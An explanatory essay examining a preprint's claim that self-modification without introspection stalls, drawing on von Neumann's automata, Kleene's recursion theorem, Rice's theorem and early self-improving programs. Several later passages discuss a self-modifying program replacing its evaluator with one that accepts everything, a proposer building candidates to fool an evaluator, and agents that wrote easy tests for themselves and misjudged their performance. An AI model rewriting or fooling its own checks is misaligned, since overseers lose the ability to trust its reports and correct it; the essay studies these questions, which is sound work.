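# Whether self-modification without introspection stalls at suboptimal fixed points

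## The claim and the ideas behind it

A self-modifying system changes its own code, weights, rules or settings, either by its own operation or through some process of variation that belongs to it. Examples include a computer virus that rewrites itself to escape detection and a line of bacteria whose genes change through copying errors. Such changes need not be improvements. *Recursive self-improvement* is the stronger idea that a system improves the part of itself that makes the improvements, so that gains might lead to further gains. The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway form of it in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", and people have disagreed ever since about whether the process would run away, level off or never properly start.

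Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argued in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system without introspection can modify itself only blindly, and that such modification, in the words of the preprint's first version, "converges to suboptimal fixed points or degrades". By introspection they mean a program's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation, which does not involve awareness or feeling. A change is blind if whatever proposed it used no description of the system and no information about why the system failed. A random edit to a line of code is blind even if a test later shows that it helped.

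The argument rests on three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- Without introspection, every change a system makes to itself is blind.
- Blind change stalls short of better states that exist, or makes the system worse.
- Introspection removes that limit.

Zhang and colleagues are more guarded in a revised text. They conjecture that, in a formal model, only an introspective architecture can sustain recursive self-modification, and they add that this architecture does not guarantee rising performance. Informally, they still make the bolder claim that systems below some critical level of self-modelling accumulate errors or level off, while systems at or above it make a real gain each round. The idea came from a pattern in language models. When a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, the answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Their explanation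 for this draws on a much older theory about machines that build machines.

### Von Neumann's critical size

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann described a puzzle. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. But a machine that builds another must somehow contain a full description of it, as well as equipment that reads the description and acts on it, so one would expect the product to be simpler than its maker.

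Von Neumann answered that both thoughts are right, on different sides of a "critical size" (his term, in a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote). A machine below this size can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines that equal or exceed it. He never precisely defined the quantity involved, which he called "complication" and described as "the potentiality to do things". He also had no good estimate of the threshold, though he expected the number of parts to run into the millions.

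To show that machines above the threshold are possible at all, he sketched one. It floats in a reservoir of elementary parts and has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever machine a blueprint describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any blueprint;
- a controller, C, which sets the other two going in the right order;
- the blueprint itself, which von Neumann called an instruction.

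The controller first has the constructor build a machine from the blueprint. It then has the copier duplicate the blueprint, inserts the duplicate into the new machine, and releases the result. If the blueprint describes A, B and C, the machine builds a second A, B and C with a blueprint of their own, so the offspring can repeat the cycle.

Write D for A + B + C and I_D for the blueprint of D. The self-reproducing machine is D with I_D inserted. I_D describes only D, so it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. The copier supplies the new machine's blueprint by duplicating I_D without interpreting it. The same string of symbols therefore serves both as instructions for building D and as material to be copied.

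Von Neumann also considered the effects of chance alterations. An arbitrary change to I_D usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. But a blueprint can also describe an additional device F that has no part in reproduction, and a change to that description turns F into a different device F′ in every later generation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the mid-20th century, he set aside crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and wanted machines that could undergo heritable mutations.

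That is hard to reconcile with how Zhang and colleagues use von Neumann. His machine holds a complete self-description, but no component reads it to look for faults. Changes occur by chance, and survival determines which ones persist. A lineage above his critical size would therefore grow more complicated through blind modification, the process that is supposed to stall. His design is a good argument that a lineage needs a description it can copy and pass on. Zhang and colleagues add the step from copying a description to simulating oneself. They replace the constructor with a simulator and present the result as a structural analogy.

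### Programs that contain their own description

A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without opening the file in which the code sits. Zhang and colleagues give a one-line example in Python which, without its type annotation, reads:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template, and the expression `c % c` fills the template with itself. `%r` inserts the string, including its quotation marks, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign, so the output is the same line. Like von Neumann's machine, the program uses one piece of text in two ways, as a pattern to follow and as data to copy whole. The quine shows that a self-description achieves little when nothing else uses it, since the program reproduces its code perfectly without checking whether the code is any good.

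Behind quines stands a general result, the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Programs are finite texts, so one can number them. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program number $e$ computes, and $\varphi_a \simeq \varphi_b$ if programs $a$ and $b$ behave identically on every input. For every total computable function $f$ there is then a program $e$ such that

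$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here $f$ is any mechanical rule that takes any program and always produces a program. Every such rule leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged, though it may well change that program's text.

To prove this, for any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be the program that takes an input $x$, runs $u$ on $u$'s own number, and then runs the program whose number $u$ outputs on $x$. We can write $d(u)$ by inserting $u$ into a template, without running $u$, so $d$ always returns a result. Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(d(u))$ from $u$, and set $e = d(v)$. On any input, $e$ first runs $v$ on $v$'s own number to get $f(d(v)) = f(e)$, then runs that program on the input, so $e$ behaves like $f(e)$.

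If $f(x)$ is the program that prints $x$, the theorem gives an $e$ that behaves like a program printing $e$, so $e$ is a quine. If $f(x)$ instead simulates $x$ for at most $T$ steps, the theorem gives a program that simulates itself for at most $T$ steps. Zhang and colleagues build their formal argument on this self-simulating program.

### Two meanings of "fixed point"

Logicians call Kleene's $e$ a fixed point of $f$. The "suboptimal fixed points" in the claim are something different, and the two are easy to confuse because the argument uses both.

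A Kleene fixed point is a program whose behaviour a given transformation leaves unchanged, whether or not the program is any good. For example, suppose $f$ replaces every program with one that halts at once and prints nothing. Any program that already behaves that way is a Kleene fixed point of $f$, even though it is useless.

A *stalling point* is a state that the modification process never leaves, or leaves only after an impractically long time. It is suboptimal if a better state exists. Suppose a program has one setting, a whole number from 0 to 5, and these six values score 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9 in order. The process moves the setting up or down by one at random and keeps the change only if the score rises. Starting from 0, it moves to 1, which scores 5, and stays there because both neighbours score lower, so it never reaches the setting that scores 9.

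The claim predicts this kind of stall, but blindness alone did not cause it. If the process could draw random moves of up to four places, it would eventually jump from 1 to 4 or 5, even though its proposals would be just as blind. A proposer with perfect knowledge of the program would also get stuck at 1 if it had to move one place at a time and could never accept a loss. A stall may therefore come from how far the proposals can move or from the rule for keeping them, and anyone who blames a lack of self-knowledge has to rule out both.

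### Proposing a change and judging it

Even that small process has two parts. The *improver* proposes moves, and the *evaluator* decides which to keep. The evaluator may be a benchmark, a reward, a proof, survival or the system's own verdict. Blindness describes only the improver, so a random improver can be paired with an excellent evaluator, or an ingenious improver with an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing.

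Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, emphasises judgement most. In his position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), he argued that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if it has informative feedback that stays aligned with the real goal, broad enough coverage of experience, and sufficient capacity and resources. Without feedback, he wrote, a process is merely self-modification. Coverage is a separate condition because even a judge that ranks behaviours correctly cannot select a better one that nobody has proposed. Schaul does not list introspection as a condition, so he and Zhang and colleagues disagree about what self-improvement requires. Neither paper settles the matter by experiment.

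The formal program of Zhang and colleagues makes the distinction even less clear. They allow its modification step to be a genetic algorithm, which mutates code at random, while the program's simulator helps to decide which mutations to keep. Introspection then improves the selection of mutations, but the mutations themselves are still random. If such a program outperformed an ordinary evolutionary search, the reason would be that it evaluated mutations better.

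### Four grades of self-access

Schaul places self-modifying agents on a spectrum according to how much of themselves they can change and how much access they have to their own workings, which allows finer comparisons between actual systems than labeling them introspective or not. At the far end, an agent can observe and modify every aspect of itself. He argues that wider powers of modification raise the ceiling on performance because an agent can always set a newly adjustable part back to its old value. In principle, then, the added freedom does no harm, though the dynamics of learning may get in the way in practice. This argument covers only what an agent can change, and does not show that seeing more of itself has the same effect.

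A system's access to its own workings also comes in degrees, and four are enough to distinguish the cases. The table uses the example of an invented program that compresses files and may edit its own code.

| Grade | What the improver can use | In the compression program |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | How well each version did | The average size of the compressed files |
| Record of own behaviour | What the system did, and where it failed | A log of the files that hardly shrank and the steps taken on them |
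| Own code | The text or structure of the system | The program's source |
| Simulation of oneself | The course of a run of the system, itself included, before a change takes effect | A trial run of the edited program, with its editing part, and a trace of what happened |

Only information that reaches the improver and affects its proposals counts. A quine contains its whole code but doesn't use it to propose changes. Even if an outside test harness runs every new version in full, the improver gets only a score if the harness returns a single number.

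Zhang and colleagues count a system as introspective only if it can simulate itself. It must build a model of its own computation, run the model on hypothetical inputs, compare the predictions with what happens, and modify itself to reduce the discrepancies. Modification is blind when the system has only a score to work from, because a score shows that a version failed but not why. Some systems fall between the two: they read their own logs or source code and compute changes from what they find. Their modifications are *directed* even though they simulate nothing, and the claim in the first version of the preprint does not account for them.

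### What would count as evidence

These intermediate systems are the natural test of the claim that everything short of introspection is blind. An experiment could give an improver a log of its failures, or its own source, and compare its proposals with random edits of similar size under the same evaluator. If the informed proposals succeed no more often, the claim gains support, because the access made no difference. If they succeed more often, and the advantage disappears when the experimenter swaps in another system's log, then the improver was using information about itself without simulating itself, and the claim is false. Counting any use of a log as introspection would rescue the claim, but it would also make it true by definition and put many ordinary programs above the threshold.

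Gains that level off are weak evidence that blind change must stall. The benchmark may have no room left at the top, the evaluator may be too noisy to detect small gains, or the proposed changes may be too small, as in the example with six settings. Better evidence would be a stall that persists in longer runs and ends when the improver gets information about itself, with the evaluator, the range of possible edits and the computing budget all unchanged. Evidence against the claim would be a blind process with *sustained improvement*, meaning here gains on a stated objective that continue over many rounds without outside changes to the system. A defender can always reply that the stall is still to come, and no finite run refutes that, so the claim is testable only if it includes a rough estimate of how soon the gains should end.

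The claim that introspection removes the limit is the hardest of the three to test, because nobody has shown that a current language model simulates itself in the required sense. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found only fragments of the ability. If a self-simulating system kept improving after an otherwise identical system without that ability had stopped, the result would strongly support the claim. If the self-simulating system also stalled while better states were still available, that would refute the bolder version of the claim but not the revised conjecture, under which introspection is necessary for sustained self-modification but doesn't guarantee any level of performance. A system that kept modifying itself successfully without the introspective architecture would refute the revised conjecture.

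## The introspection threshold argument

Zhang and colleagues build their introspective architecture from a simulator, an evaluator and a modifier, which together turn the text of one program into the text of another. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that some program applies this procedure to its own text.

### Building the program

The simulator $f_T$ takes a program's source code $x$ and runs it for at most $T$ steps. Without this limit, the simulator would return nothing for programs that never halt, and Kleene's theorem covers only rules that always return a result. $T$ may vary from run to run, as long as every simulation ends.

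The evaluator, $V$, assesses the record of the run, and the modifier, $M$, edits the code in response. The three steps compose into one function:

$$f = M \circ V \circ f_T$$

The rightmost part acts first, so $f$ simulates $x$, evaluates what happened and returns an edited program. If $x$ is the invented file compressor, the simulator might run it on a few sample files. $V$ might then flag the photographs, which took most of the steps and hardly shrank, and $M$ might add a line that skips photographs.

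All three parts always finish, so Kleene's theorem applies to $f$ and gives a program $\omega$ with

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{f(\omega)}$$

Zhang and colleagues describe $\omega$ as a program that evaluates and modifies its own source, but their equation doesn't quite show this. Since $f(\omega)$ is already the edited program, the equation means that $\omega$ behaves exactly like its edited version. Taken literally, the equation describes a program that their own procedure cannot improve.

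The repair is to let $g(x)$ be the program that prints $f(x)$. We can write that program down without running it, so $g$ always returns a result, and Kleene's theorem gives an $\omega$ that behaves like $g(\omega)$. Running $\omega$ now prints an edited version of $\omega$, as intended. The appendix to the revised preprint describes such a program directly. The program has a body and a stored description of the body, and a part of the body called the kernel recovers the full source from the description.

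We call this program $S_0$. It outputs a program $S_1$, which outputs $S_2$, and so on. If the designer chooses $M$ and $V$ so that each program scores higher than the one before, the sequence is what Zhang and colleagues call recursive introspective self-improvement. Meeting that condition is most of the problem. The construction shows how a program can obtain its own text and act on it, but not how to choose an $M$ and a $V$ that keep finding improvements.

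The complete introspective architecture also does not ensure that the edits are informed. $M$ gets all its information about the simulated run through $V$. If $V$ returns only a score, or if $M$ is a genetic algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues allow, the program can still propose every edit blindly.

The program $\omega$ also can't simulate a full run of itself, whatever the value of $T$. A step-by-step simulator needs at least one step of its own for each step it reproduces, so a $T$-step simulation covers at most $T$ steps. A full run of $\omega$ takes longer, because it includes a $T$-step simulation followed by the evaluation and the edit. The simulation therefore always ends before the simulated $\omega$ has finished editing. $\omega$ can still examine how it handles an ordinary task if the task comes early in the run.

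### From a thesis to a conjecture

The conjecture in the revised preprint is about architecture, whereas the thesis in the first version was about results. Under the conjecture, a system's first self-improving program must have the structure just described for recursive self-modification to continue. Zhang and colleagues say that whether performance rises depends on the evaluator, the modifier, the objective and whether the edited versions still work. They also acknowledge that the construction "does not by itself prove the threshold thesis".

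The change is larger than it looks, because self-modification is not the same as self-improvement. A program that rewrote itself forever without getting better would be sustaining recursive self-modification, while a program that steadily got better by changing its task code but not its improver might not count as recursive at all. The conjecture could therefore be true even if systems without introspection kept improving indefinitely and introspective systems stopped improving.

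Zhang and colleagues obtain a guarantee of optimal changes in one special case. They replace $V$ with a proof checker and $M$ with a search through proofs, and show that the result is equivalent to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The guarantee comes from requiring a proof, so it doesn't extend to introspective programs with other evaluators.

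Three theorems (A1 to A3) address the general case. They concern which programs a self-modifying system can reach, what the system must contain, and what it can determine in advance about its changes.

### Theorem A1: every program is within reach

Let $\omega$ be an introspective program of the standard form, and let $t$ be any source code. By Theorem A1, some finite series of self-modifications leads from $\omega$ to $t$, and every program along the way, except perhaps $t$ itself, is still a working introspective program. The program can therefore change any part of its code, including the parts that do the modifying.

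The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every edit and a modifier that lists all possible texts. The program stores the current text as inert data and leaves its working parts unchanged. Every finite text appears in the list, so the modifier reaches $t$ after finitely many steps. A final edit, by a modifier that always returns $t$, replaces the whole program with $t$. Zhang and colleagues also show that the program can replace its kernel and keep running if it installs the new kernel before handing over control.

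This is purely blind search, because the modifier uses no information about the program or its failures and the evaluator accepts every change. If the proof is relevant to the stalling claim at all, it is evidence against it, because it shows that an uninformed process can reach every program, including the best ones.

Reaching a program in this way has little practical value. There are $256^{100}$ texts of 100 bytes, which is more than $10^{240}$, so a search through them would never finish. The search would also have no way to identify $t$ when it got there. The last step's modifier contains $t$, so whoever sets up the series must already have the program that the system is supposed to discover. $t$ can be any program, even one that halts at once and does nothing.

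Zhang and colleagues point out that a more selective evaluator restricts the path a system actually takes without changing which programs are reachable in principle. They are right, but this means the theorem implies little about any particular system. The earlier process with six settings, which got stuck at setting 1, can be built as an introspective program. $M$ proposes a neighbouring setting, and $V$ simulates the altered program and accepts it only if its score rises. The program simulates and evaluates itself before every change, and Theorem A1 applies to its architecture, yet it still gets stuck at setting 1. This is a small counterexample to the stronger claim that introspection brings a real gain each round.

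### Theorem A2: what a self-modifying system must contain

Theorem A2 comes closest to supporting the conjecture, since it concludes that a certain structure is necessary. It has two hypotheses:

- *Self-containment*: nobody supplies the system with its own source code, so whatever it has about itself comes from inside.
- *Directedness*: the system computes each edit itself, from its current source and any inputs it receives, such as a reward.

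A system has *complete directed self-modification* if it can write any prescribed text at any place in its source, leave everything else unchanged, and keep this ability afterwards. The last condition can apply only to some edits, because any system that overwrote itself with a program that does nothing would lose the ability.

The proof starts with an edit that changes nothing. To carry it out, the system must write out its entire source, symbol for symbol, so it can produce a complete description of itself (Lemma A5). A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself along with anything else, because the copy would already be as long as the whole. The system must therefore store a description of its body and use an interpreter to expand it (Lemma A6). The body, description and interpreter together form the structure that is necessary according to Theorem A2.

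A quine has all of these, and so does von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. No step in the proof derives a simulator, or an evaluator that compares the system's predictions with what happens. Zhang and colleagues have derived only self-description, which is not enough to meet their own threshold. This does not support their conclusion that complete directed self-modification and the introspective architecture are equivalent.

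It also can't show that blind modification stalls, because the directedness hypothesis restricts the theorem to systems that compute their own edits, which excludes blind modification.

Directedness also excludes less than the word "blind" suggests. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of edits that the system does not compute: physical damage to the code and changes made by an outside agent. A program that chooses its edits with a pseudorandom number generator does compute them, so it satisfies the hypothesis even though it uses no information about itself. Suppose stray radiation produced exactly the same series of edits in a second copy of the program, under the same evaluator. The first copy would count as directed and the second as blind, but either both would stall at the same place or neither would stall. This is because stalling depends on which edits a search tries and which it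 keeps, while the distinction between directed and blind depends only on whether the system computes its edits.

Lemma A5 has its own gap, because it covers only systems that modify themselves by writing out a complete successor, as $\omega$ does. Many programs instead edit themselves in place. In a program that occupies a million bytes of memory, a single instruction can change one byte and leave the rest as they were. Such a program can keep its source unchanged by doing nothing, without producing any of it.

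A program that can write to every address can usually read from every address too, so Zhang and colleagues could reply that it can print itself if required. But a program that reads its own running code needs no separate description of itself, so the structure in Theorem A2 still doesn't follow. They could also treat the computer's memory as an outside supplier of source code, but then almost every ordinary self-modifying program would violate self-containment, and the theorem would apply to very little.

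### When an agent receives its own source

Many agents that rewrite their own code access it by opening the files that contain it. Zhang and colleagues accept that such an agent needs no internal self-description. But they place it below the threshold because, they argue, its dependence on external scaffolding means its modifications are not autonomous.

Kleene's theorem suggests that this dependence makes no difference to what an agent can do. Suppose an agent receives a source text $s$ from a file and an input $y$, and write $\psi(s, y)$ for its response. For any text $x$, let $f(x)$ be the program that responds to $y$ with $\psi(x, y)$. The theorem gives a program $e$ such that

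$$\varphi_e(y) = \psi(e, y)$$

for every input $y$ on which the agent responds. So $e$ has no file to open, but it responds just as the agent would if the file contained $e$. Any method of analysing and editing one's own source has a self-contained version that reconstructs the source first. The reconstruction costs some time and makes the program longer, but it adds no information that the file lacked.

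Self-containment may well matter to someone who wants to know if a system could keep going without its makers, but it doesn't help predict when gains will stop. An agent that opens its own files can use its source code and its record of failures to make fully directed changes. If those changes keep succeeding, the agent's reliance on a file system is no reason to discount them.

### Theorem A3: no general test for improvement

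Theorem A3 concerns the evaluator. A program counts as good if it reaches a chosen level on a measure of performance that depends only on what the program computes. If some programs are good and some are not, then no procedure that always gives an answer can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is good.

This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers all properties of this kind. Suppose that a program that never returns anything isn't good, and choose some program $h$ that is. For any program $p$ and input $y$, we can write a new program that first runs $p$ on $y$ and, if that finishes, then behaves like $h$. The new program is good exactly if $p$ halts on $y$. We could therefore use a perfect test for goodness to decide which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If a program that never returns anything does count as good, the same argument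 works with an $h$ that isn't.

This applies to self-improvement if we hold the current program fixed and call a replacement good when it performs better. As long as a better program exists, no evaluator can judge all possible replacements correctly, so any evaluator will accept some bad ones or fail to accept some good ones.

The proof doesn't depend on where a replacement came from or how much information the system has about itself. It holds for an introspective program, a random search and a committee of engineers following a fixed procedure, so it can't explain why one of them would stall and another would not. Zhang and colleagues avoid the obstacle by judging only what a program does within $T$ steps, which is always decidable, but a blind search can do the same with a benchmark and a time limit.

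The lack of a perfect test also doesn't imply that improvement stops. An evaluator could accept only the changes it can confirm and go on finding such changes indefinitely. Proving that improvement stops would require showing that the confirmable changes run out, which Theorem A3 doesn't address. Zhang and colleagues write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and approaches it only as $T$ grows without limit. On that account, an introspective system with a fixed horizon may also end up short of the optimum.

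*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a sharper version of the result, again using Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose a gate examines every proposed replacement for a program and always outputs "accept" or "reject". The theorem lets us write a candidate that contains its own description, runs the gate on itself, and bases its behavior on the output. If the gate accepts it, the candidate performs worse than the current program, and if the gate rejects it, the candidate performs better, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

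The same paper extends the argument from judging to searching. A searcher's job may be easier, since it only has to return one improvement from a stream of proposals whenever the stream contains one. But no searcher can always succeed, even if it can read the code that generates the stream, because that code can include the same trick. Guarantees become possible again when evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite.

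These are worst cases, and a random edit would hardly ever produce such a candidate, but a proposer that could read its evaluator's code might construct one directly. The self-reference that Zhang and colleagues treat as the threshold for reliable improvement can thus also be used to build programs that no evaluator can judge correctly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify, from the inside, that it or a modified successor is generally capable. That result does not rule out real gains on particular tasks and finite benchmarks.

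### What blind change can reach in the limit

Zhang and colleagues' best reply to all this is that their argument never required blind change to be powerless. In a remark on Theorem A2, they allow that with random mutation, outcomes "may be reachable in the limit". They object that the system does not compute the edits. They identify undirected change with the degenerative side of von Neumann's threshold and with model collapse, the decline that can occur when language models train on their own outputs.

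The concession is sensible. If blind search can eventually find better programs, the question becomes how long it takes compared with informed search. A million rounds may be acceptable for a colony of bacteria but impractical for a laboratory that pays for each one. None of the three theorems includes a running time or a success rate, so we can't use them to determine whether blind search would be fast enough for a given system.

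The identification with von Neumann's degenerative side also conflicts with the rest of Zhang and colleagues' text. Elsewhere they explain that a self-reproducing machine can turn random noise into useful mutations, and that these mutations, which are blind, can then produce more sophisticated machines automatically through inheritance.

In computability theory, a process computes an answer "in the limit" if it may revise that answer any finite number of times before settling. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) discusses such processes, which bear on how anyone could recognise a stall. For example, a process that has to say whether a program halts can answer "no" at first, run the program one step at a time, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and always ends up correct, but while it is still "no", there is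 no general way to know whether it will change.

Lu proves that no procedure can take an arbitrary process of this kind and always name a stage after which its answer will not change, even when every process changes its answer at most once. The same limit may apply to a self-modifying program that has kept the same code for a long time. It may have stalled permanently or be one round away from its next successful edit, and no method can tell which in every case. Particular systems can be easier to assess. In the example with six settings, checking both neighbours shows that the process is stuck.

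### Rewards from outside

Zhang and colleagues also consider a system that receives its rewards from outside. They say a reward can replace the evaluator in selecting among changes, but can't give the system the access to its own code that it needs to write them. Theorem A2 therefore still holds. They add that outside selection avoids the obstacle in Theorem A3 but makes the system dependent on an external judge, and that full autonomy would require a system to judge changes itself.

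The point about access is fair, subject to the doubts about Lemma A5, but the point about Theorem A3 is less convincing. If the outside judge follows a fixed procedure, Rice's theorem applies to it as well. A judge can avoid having to predict anything by measuring how a new version performs, but a system can test its own successors in the same way, and in both cases the measurements cover only a finite stretch of behaviour.

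Dependence on an external judge may not be much of a drawback, either. An introspective program can rewrite every part of itself, including its evaluator, which it could replace with one that accepts everything. In a corollary to Theorem A1, Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a boundary outside the program's reach can protect a safety rule unconditionally. The same reasoning applies to the standard a system uses to judge its own improvements.

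Some experimental evidence supports this. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that developed both their strategies and their own tests over several rounds. Weaker agents often found part of a useful strategy and then spoiled it, while keeping the easy tests they had written. Stronger agents were steadier but could still misjudge their performance when they were used in conditions their tests didn't match. Two simple safeguards did not reliably fix this: allowing the tests only to get harder, and checking that they could distinguish a strategy from a trivial one. The paper concludes that reliable self-improvement needs an external verdict that the agent cannot write, observe or directly optimise. An agent with more insight into its own workings would still need that verdict if it wrote its own tests.

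A flawed judge can also bring progress close to a halt by itself. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines a gate that should admit useful changes to a system's parameters and block dangerous ones, when the permitted risk shrinks at each step. If the permitted risk at step $n$ is proportional to $1/n^p$, with $p$ greater than 1, a gate that only classifies changes as safe or dangerous cannot do both indefinitely. If the permitted risk falls more slowly, the total benefit from such a gate still grows more slowly than any power of $n$ over practical horizons, while the benefit from a gate that verifies each change grows in proportion to $n$. The paper is about safety rather than performance, but unlike the threshold argument, it derives a slowdown from stated assumptions about the judge's errors and the permitted risk.

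### Where introspection could make a difference

No one seems to have published a reply to the preprint yet, but another of Lu's theorems limits what introspection could contribute. Lu describes an agent by the resources it can consult, such as a database or a teacher, and asks which yes-or-no questions a program with those resources can decide, given unlimited time. Self-modification adds no questions to that set, because a single fixed program with the same resources can simulate the agent's entire history, treating its solver, evaluator and improver as data that changes from step to step.

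Given the same resources, neither an introspective program nor one that edits itself pseudorandomly can decide anything that an ordinary fixed program can't. If introspection helps, it must improve speed, resource use or reliability. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem and Rice's theorem, which don't measure any of these.

Lu's limit also doesn't imply that practical gains must end. Suppose an agent has a slow but correct test for whether a number is prime. At each stage it tests one more number and stores the answer in a table it can consult quickly. The range of numbers it handles quickly grows for as long as it has memory. Every change is a gain and there is no point at which the agent must stall, even though it doesn't simulate itself, look for faults or consider why it was slow. This contradicts the thesis in the first version of the preprint. It doesn't refute the conjecture,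 because the agent never changes its method of improvement and so its progress isn't recursive.

Lu also ran a small experiment in which the method did change. An agent had to learn a hidden yes-or-no rule by questioning a teacher that always answered correctly, and twelve well-chosen questions were enough to settle every case. Agents were scored on the share of future answers they could already be sure of, averaged over the stages of questioning. Halfway through, the most common kinds of input changed. After that, agents that kept their old questioning program averaged 9 per cent, and agents that revised it averaged 50 per cent. A fixed rule that chose each question by its value on the current sample averaged 53 per cent and examined about one sixty-fifth as many samples.

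The revising agents had also accepted edits before the change, because those edits scored better on the available samples. Their true coverage was already at its maximum, so it could not rise. An observer who counted accepted edits would have wrongly concluded that the program was still improving itself.

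## Three early programs that changed themselves and stopped

Programmers built self-modifying programs decades before anyone proposed an introspection threshold. In three early ones, the improver had very different access to what it was improving. R. M. Friedberg's learning machine (1958) changed a program's instructions at random and tallied which ones were present when the program succeeded. The program Mike Perry wrote for his doctorate (1984) adjusted a copy of itself, tested it, and then replaced itself with the copy. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko (conceived in 1976) could read and rewrite the rules it worked by.

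| Program | What the improver could use | What it could change | What judged the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedberg's machine | A tally of the instructions present in successful runs | The 64 instructions of a small program | A check of the program's answer |
| Perry's program | Test scores, and perhaps a record of which changes had helped | The problem-solving rules of a copy | Timed test problems |
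| Eurisko | Its own rules, and records of how each had performed | Its rules, their format and some of its code | Simulations, its own ratings, and Lenat |

### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg wanted computers to do tasks without being given an exact method. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that he had used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer, "Herman", along with a "Teacher" and a "Learner". One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and store the answer at an assigned memory location.

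A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions, and the machine ran it and recorded whether it succeeded. Friedberg's learning rule treated each location in the program separately, favouring the candidate instruction most often associated with success there. The rule itself never changed, so any gains would not have been recursive.

Marvin Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field he submitted in 1960, that Friedberg's machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance. Pure chance here means drawing a completely new program each time and remembering nothing. If one random program in 10,000 solved a task, chance would need about 10,000 attempts on average, and the machine would need about ten million. The 1959 conference paper *Some experiments in machine learning* called the technique "far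 from being a feasible way to program a computer".

A learner can do worse than random guessing if its steps are too small. Friedberg's machine changed one instruction at a time, and in most programs such a change has either no effect or a very large one. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. On a plateau, a search with small steps keeps testing near copies of a program that doesn't work, while a random guess tries an unrelated program.

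Minsky thought the deeper problem was *credit assignment*, working out which of many decisions deserve credit for a success. Instructions work in groups, but the machine graded them one by one. Suppose one instruction stores a result in cell 5 or cell 6, a later one reads from cell 5 or cell 6, and the program works whenever the two cells match. Over many random trials, the program succeeds half the time with each of the four possible instructions. Their tallies come out equal and don't show that storing in cell 5 goes with reading from cell 5. The machine collected information about its own program, but couldn't work out from it what to change.

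In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the generator and the scoring, and gave the machine a few useful instructions to start from. According to Minsky, it then did only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and colleagues also ran versions without the scoring and concluded that grading individual instructions could help, because the versions with scoring generally did better. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had only enlarged the steps, making the search more like pure chance, and he wanted better-than-chance results before anyone credited the learning.

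Both views could be partly right. The tallies may have helped a search that took small steps, but the small steps may have hurt it more than the tallies helped. But this is poor evidence that the machine stalled because it lacked self-knowledge, since the search that beat it had none.

Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they divided a problem into parts and dealt with the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this demonstration used no reinforcement of instructions. Dividing a problem can help without reinforcement, even when every attempt is random. If random attempts solve each of two independent parts once in 1,000 tries, they solve both together once in a million, but solving one part and then the other takes about 2,000 tries.

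### Perry's doctor and patient

Perry received his doctorate in computer science in Colorado in 1984, and the Lifeboat Foundation gives his thesis title as *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence*. This account is second-hand and includes no test scores. It comes from Hal Finney's online post *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (1999), which summarised an article Perry had written about the project.

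The program began as two identical copies, which Finney called the doctor and the patient. The doctor altered the patient's *heuristics*, its rules of thumb for solving problems, and then gave the patient a problem to work on for a fixed time. One was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The quality of the patient's solution was its "IQ", which the doctor used to decide what to alter next. After a while, a copy of the improved patient overwrote the doctor, and the cycle began again.

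Perry hoped that each new doctor would be better at improving patients, so the gains would compound. The improved doctor did find a few more improvements, which the program adopted, but after two or three rounds no doctor could find any more.

The design assumes that a patient that gets better at solving test problems, such as route-finding, also gets better at a doctor's job of improving programs. That assumption may have failed. A patient could get better at planning routes without getting better at choosing edits, and the copying step would then pass on nothing useful to the next doctor. The tests may also have had a ceiling, since no program can beat the shortest route.

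Finney warned against concluding from this failure that self-improvement is impossible. Perry had deliberately made the starting program very simple, and it had few ways to change. Finney first explained the stop as a local optimum, a version that none of the available changes could improve, like the setting that trapped the six-setting process described earlier. He added that people can easily see when a crude program is stuck this way, but might not recognise it in a system as intelligent as themselves.

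### Finney's intelligence gain

Finney's other explanation was that a program may become harder to improve as it gets better, because it also gets more complicated. He compared this to amplification in physics and suggested a ratio:

$$\text{intelligence gain} = \frac{\text{percentage increase in ability}}{\text{percentage increase in complexity}}$$

If a program becomes 10 per cent more able and 20 per cent more complicated, its gain is 0.5. A 50 per cent increase in ability with a 25 per cent increase in complexity gives a gain of 2. Finney argued that exponential improvement needs a gain above 1, and that a program could pass through a range where the gain was high and then enter one where it was low.

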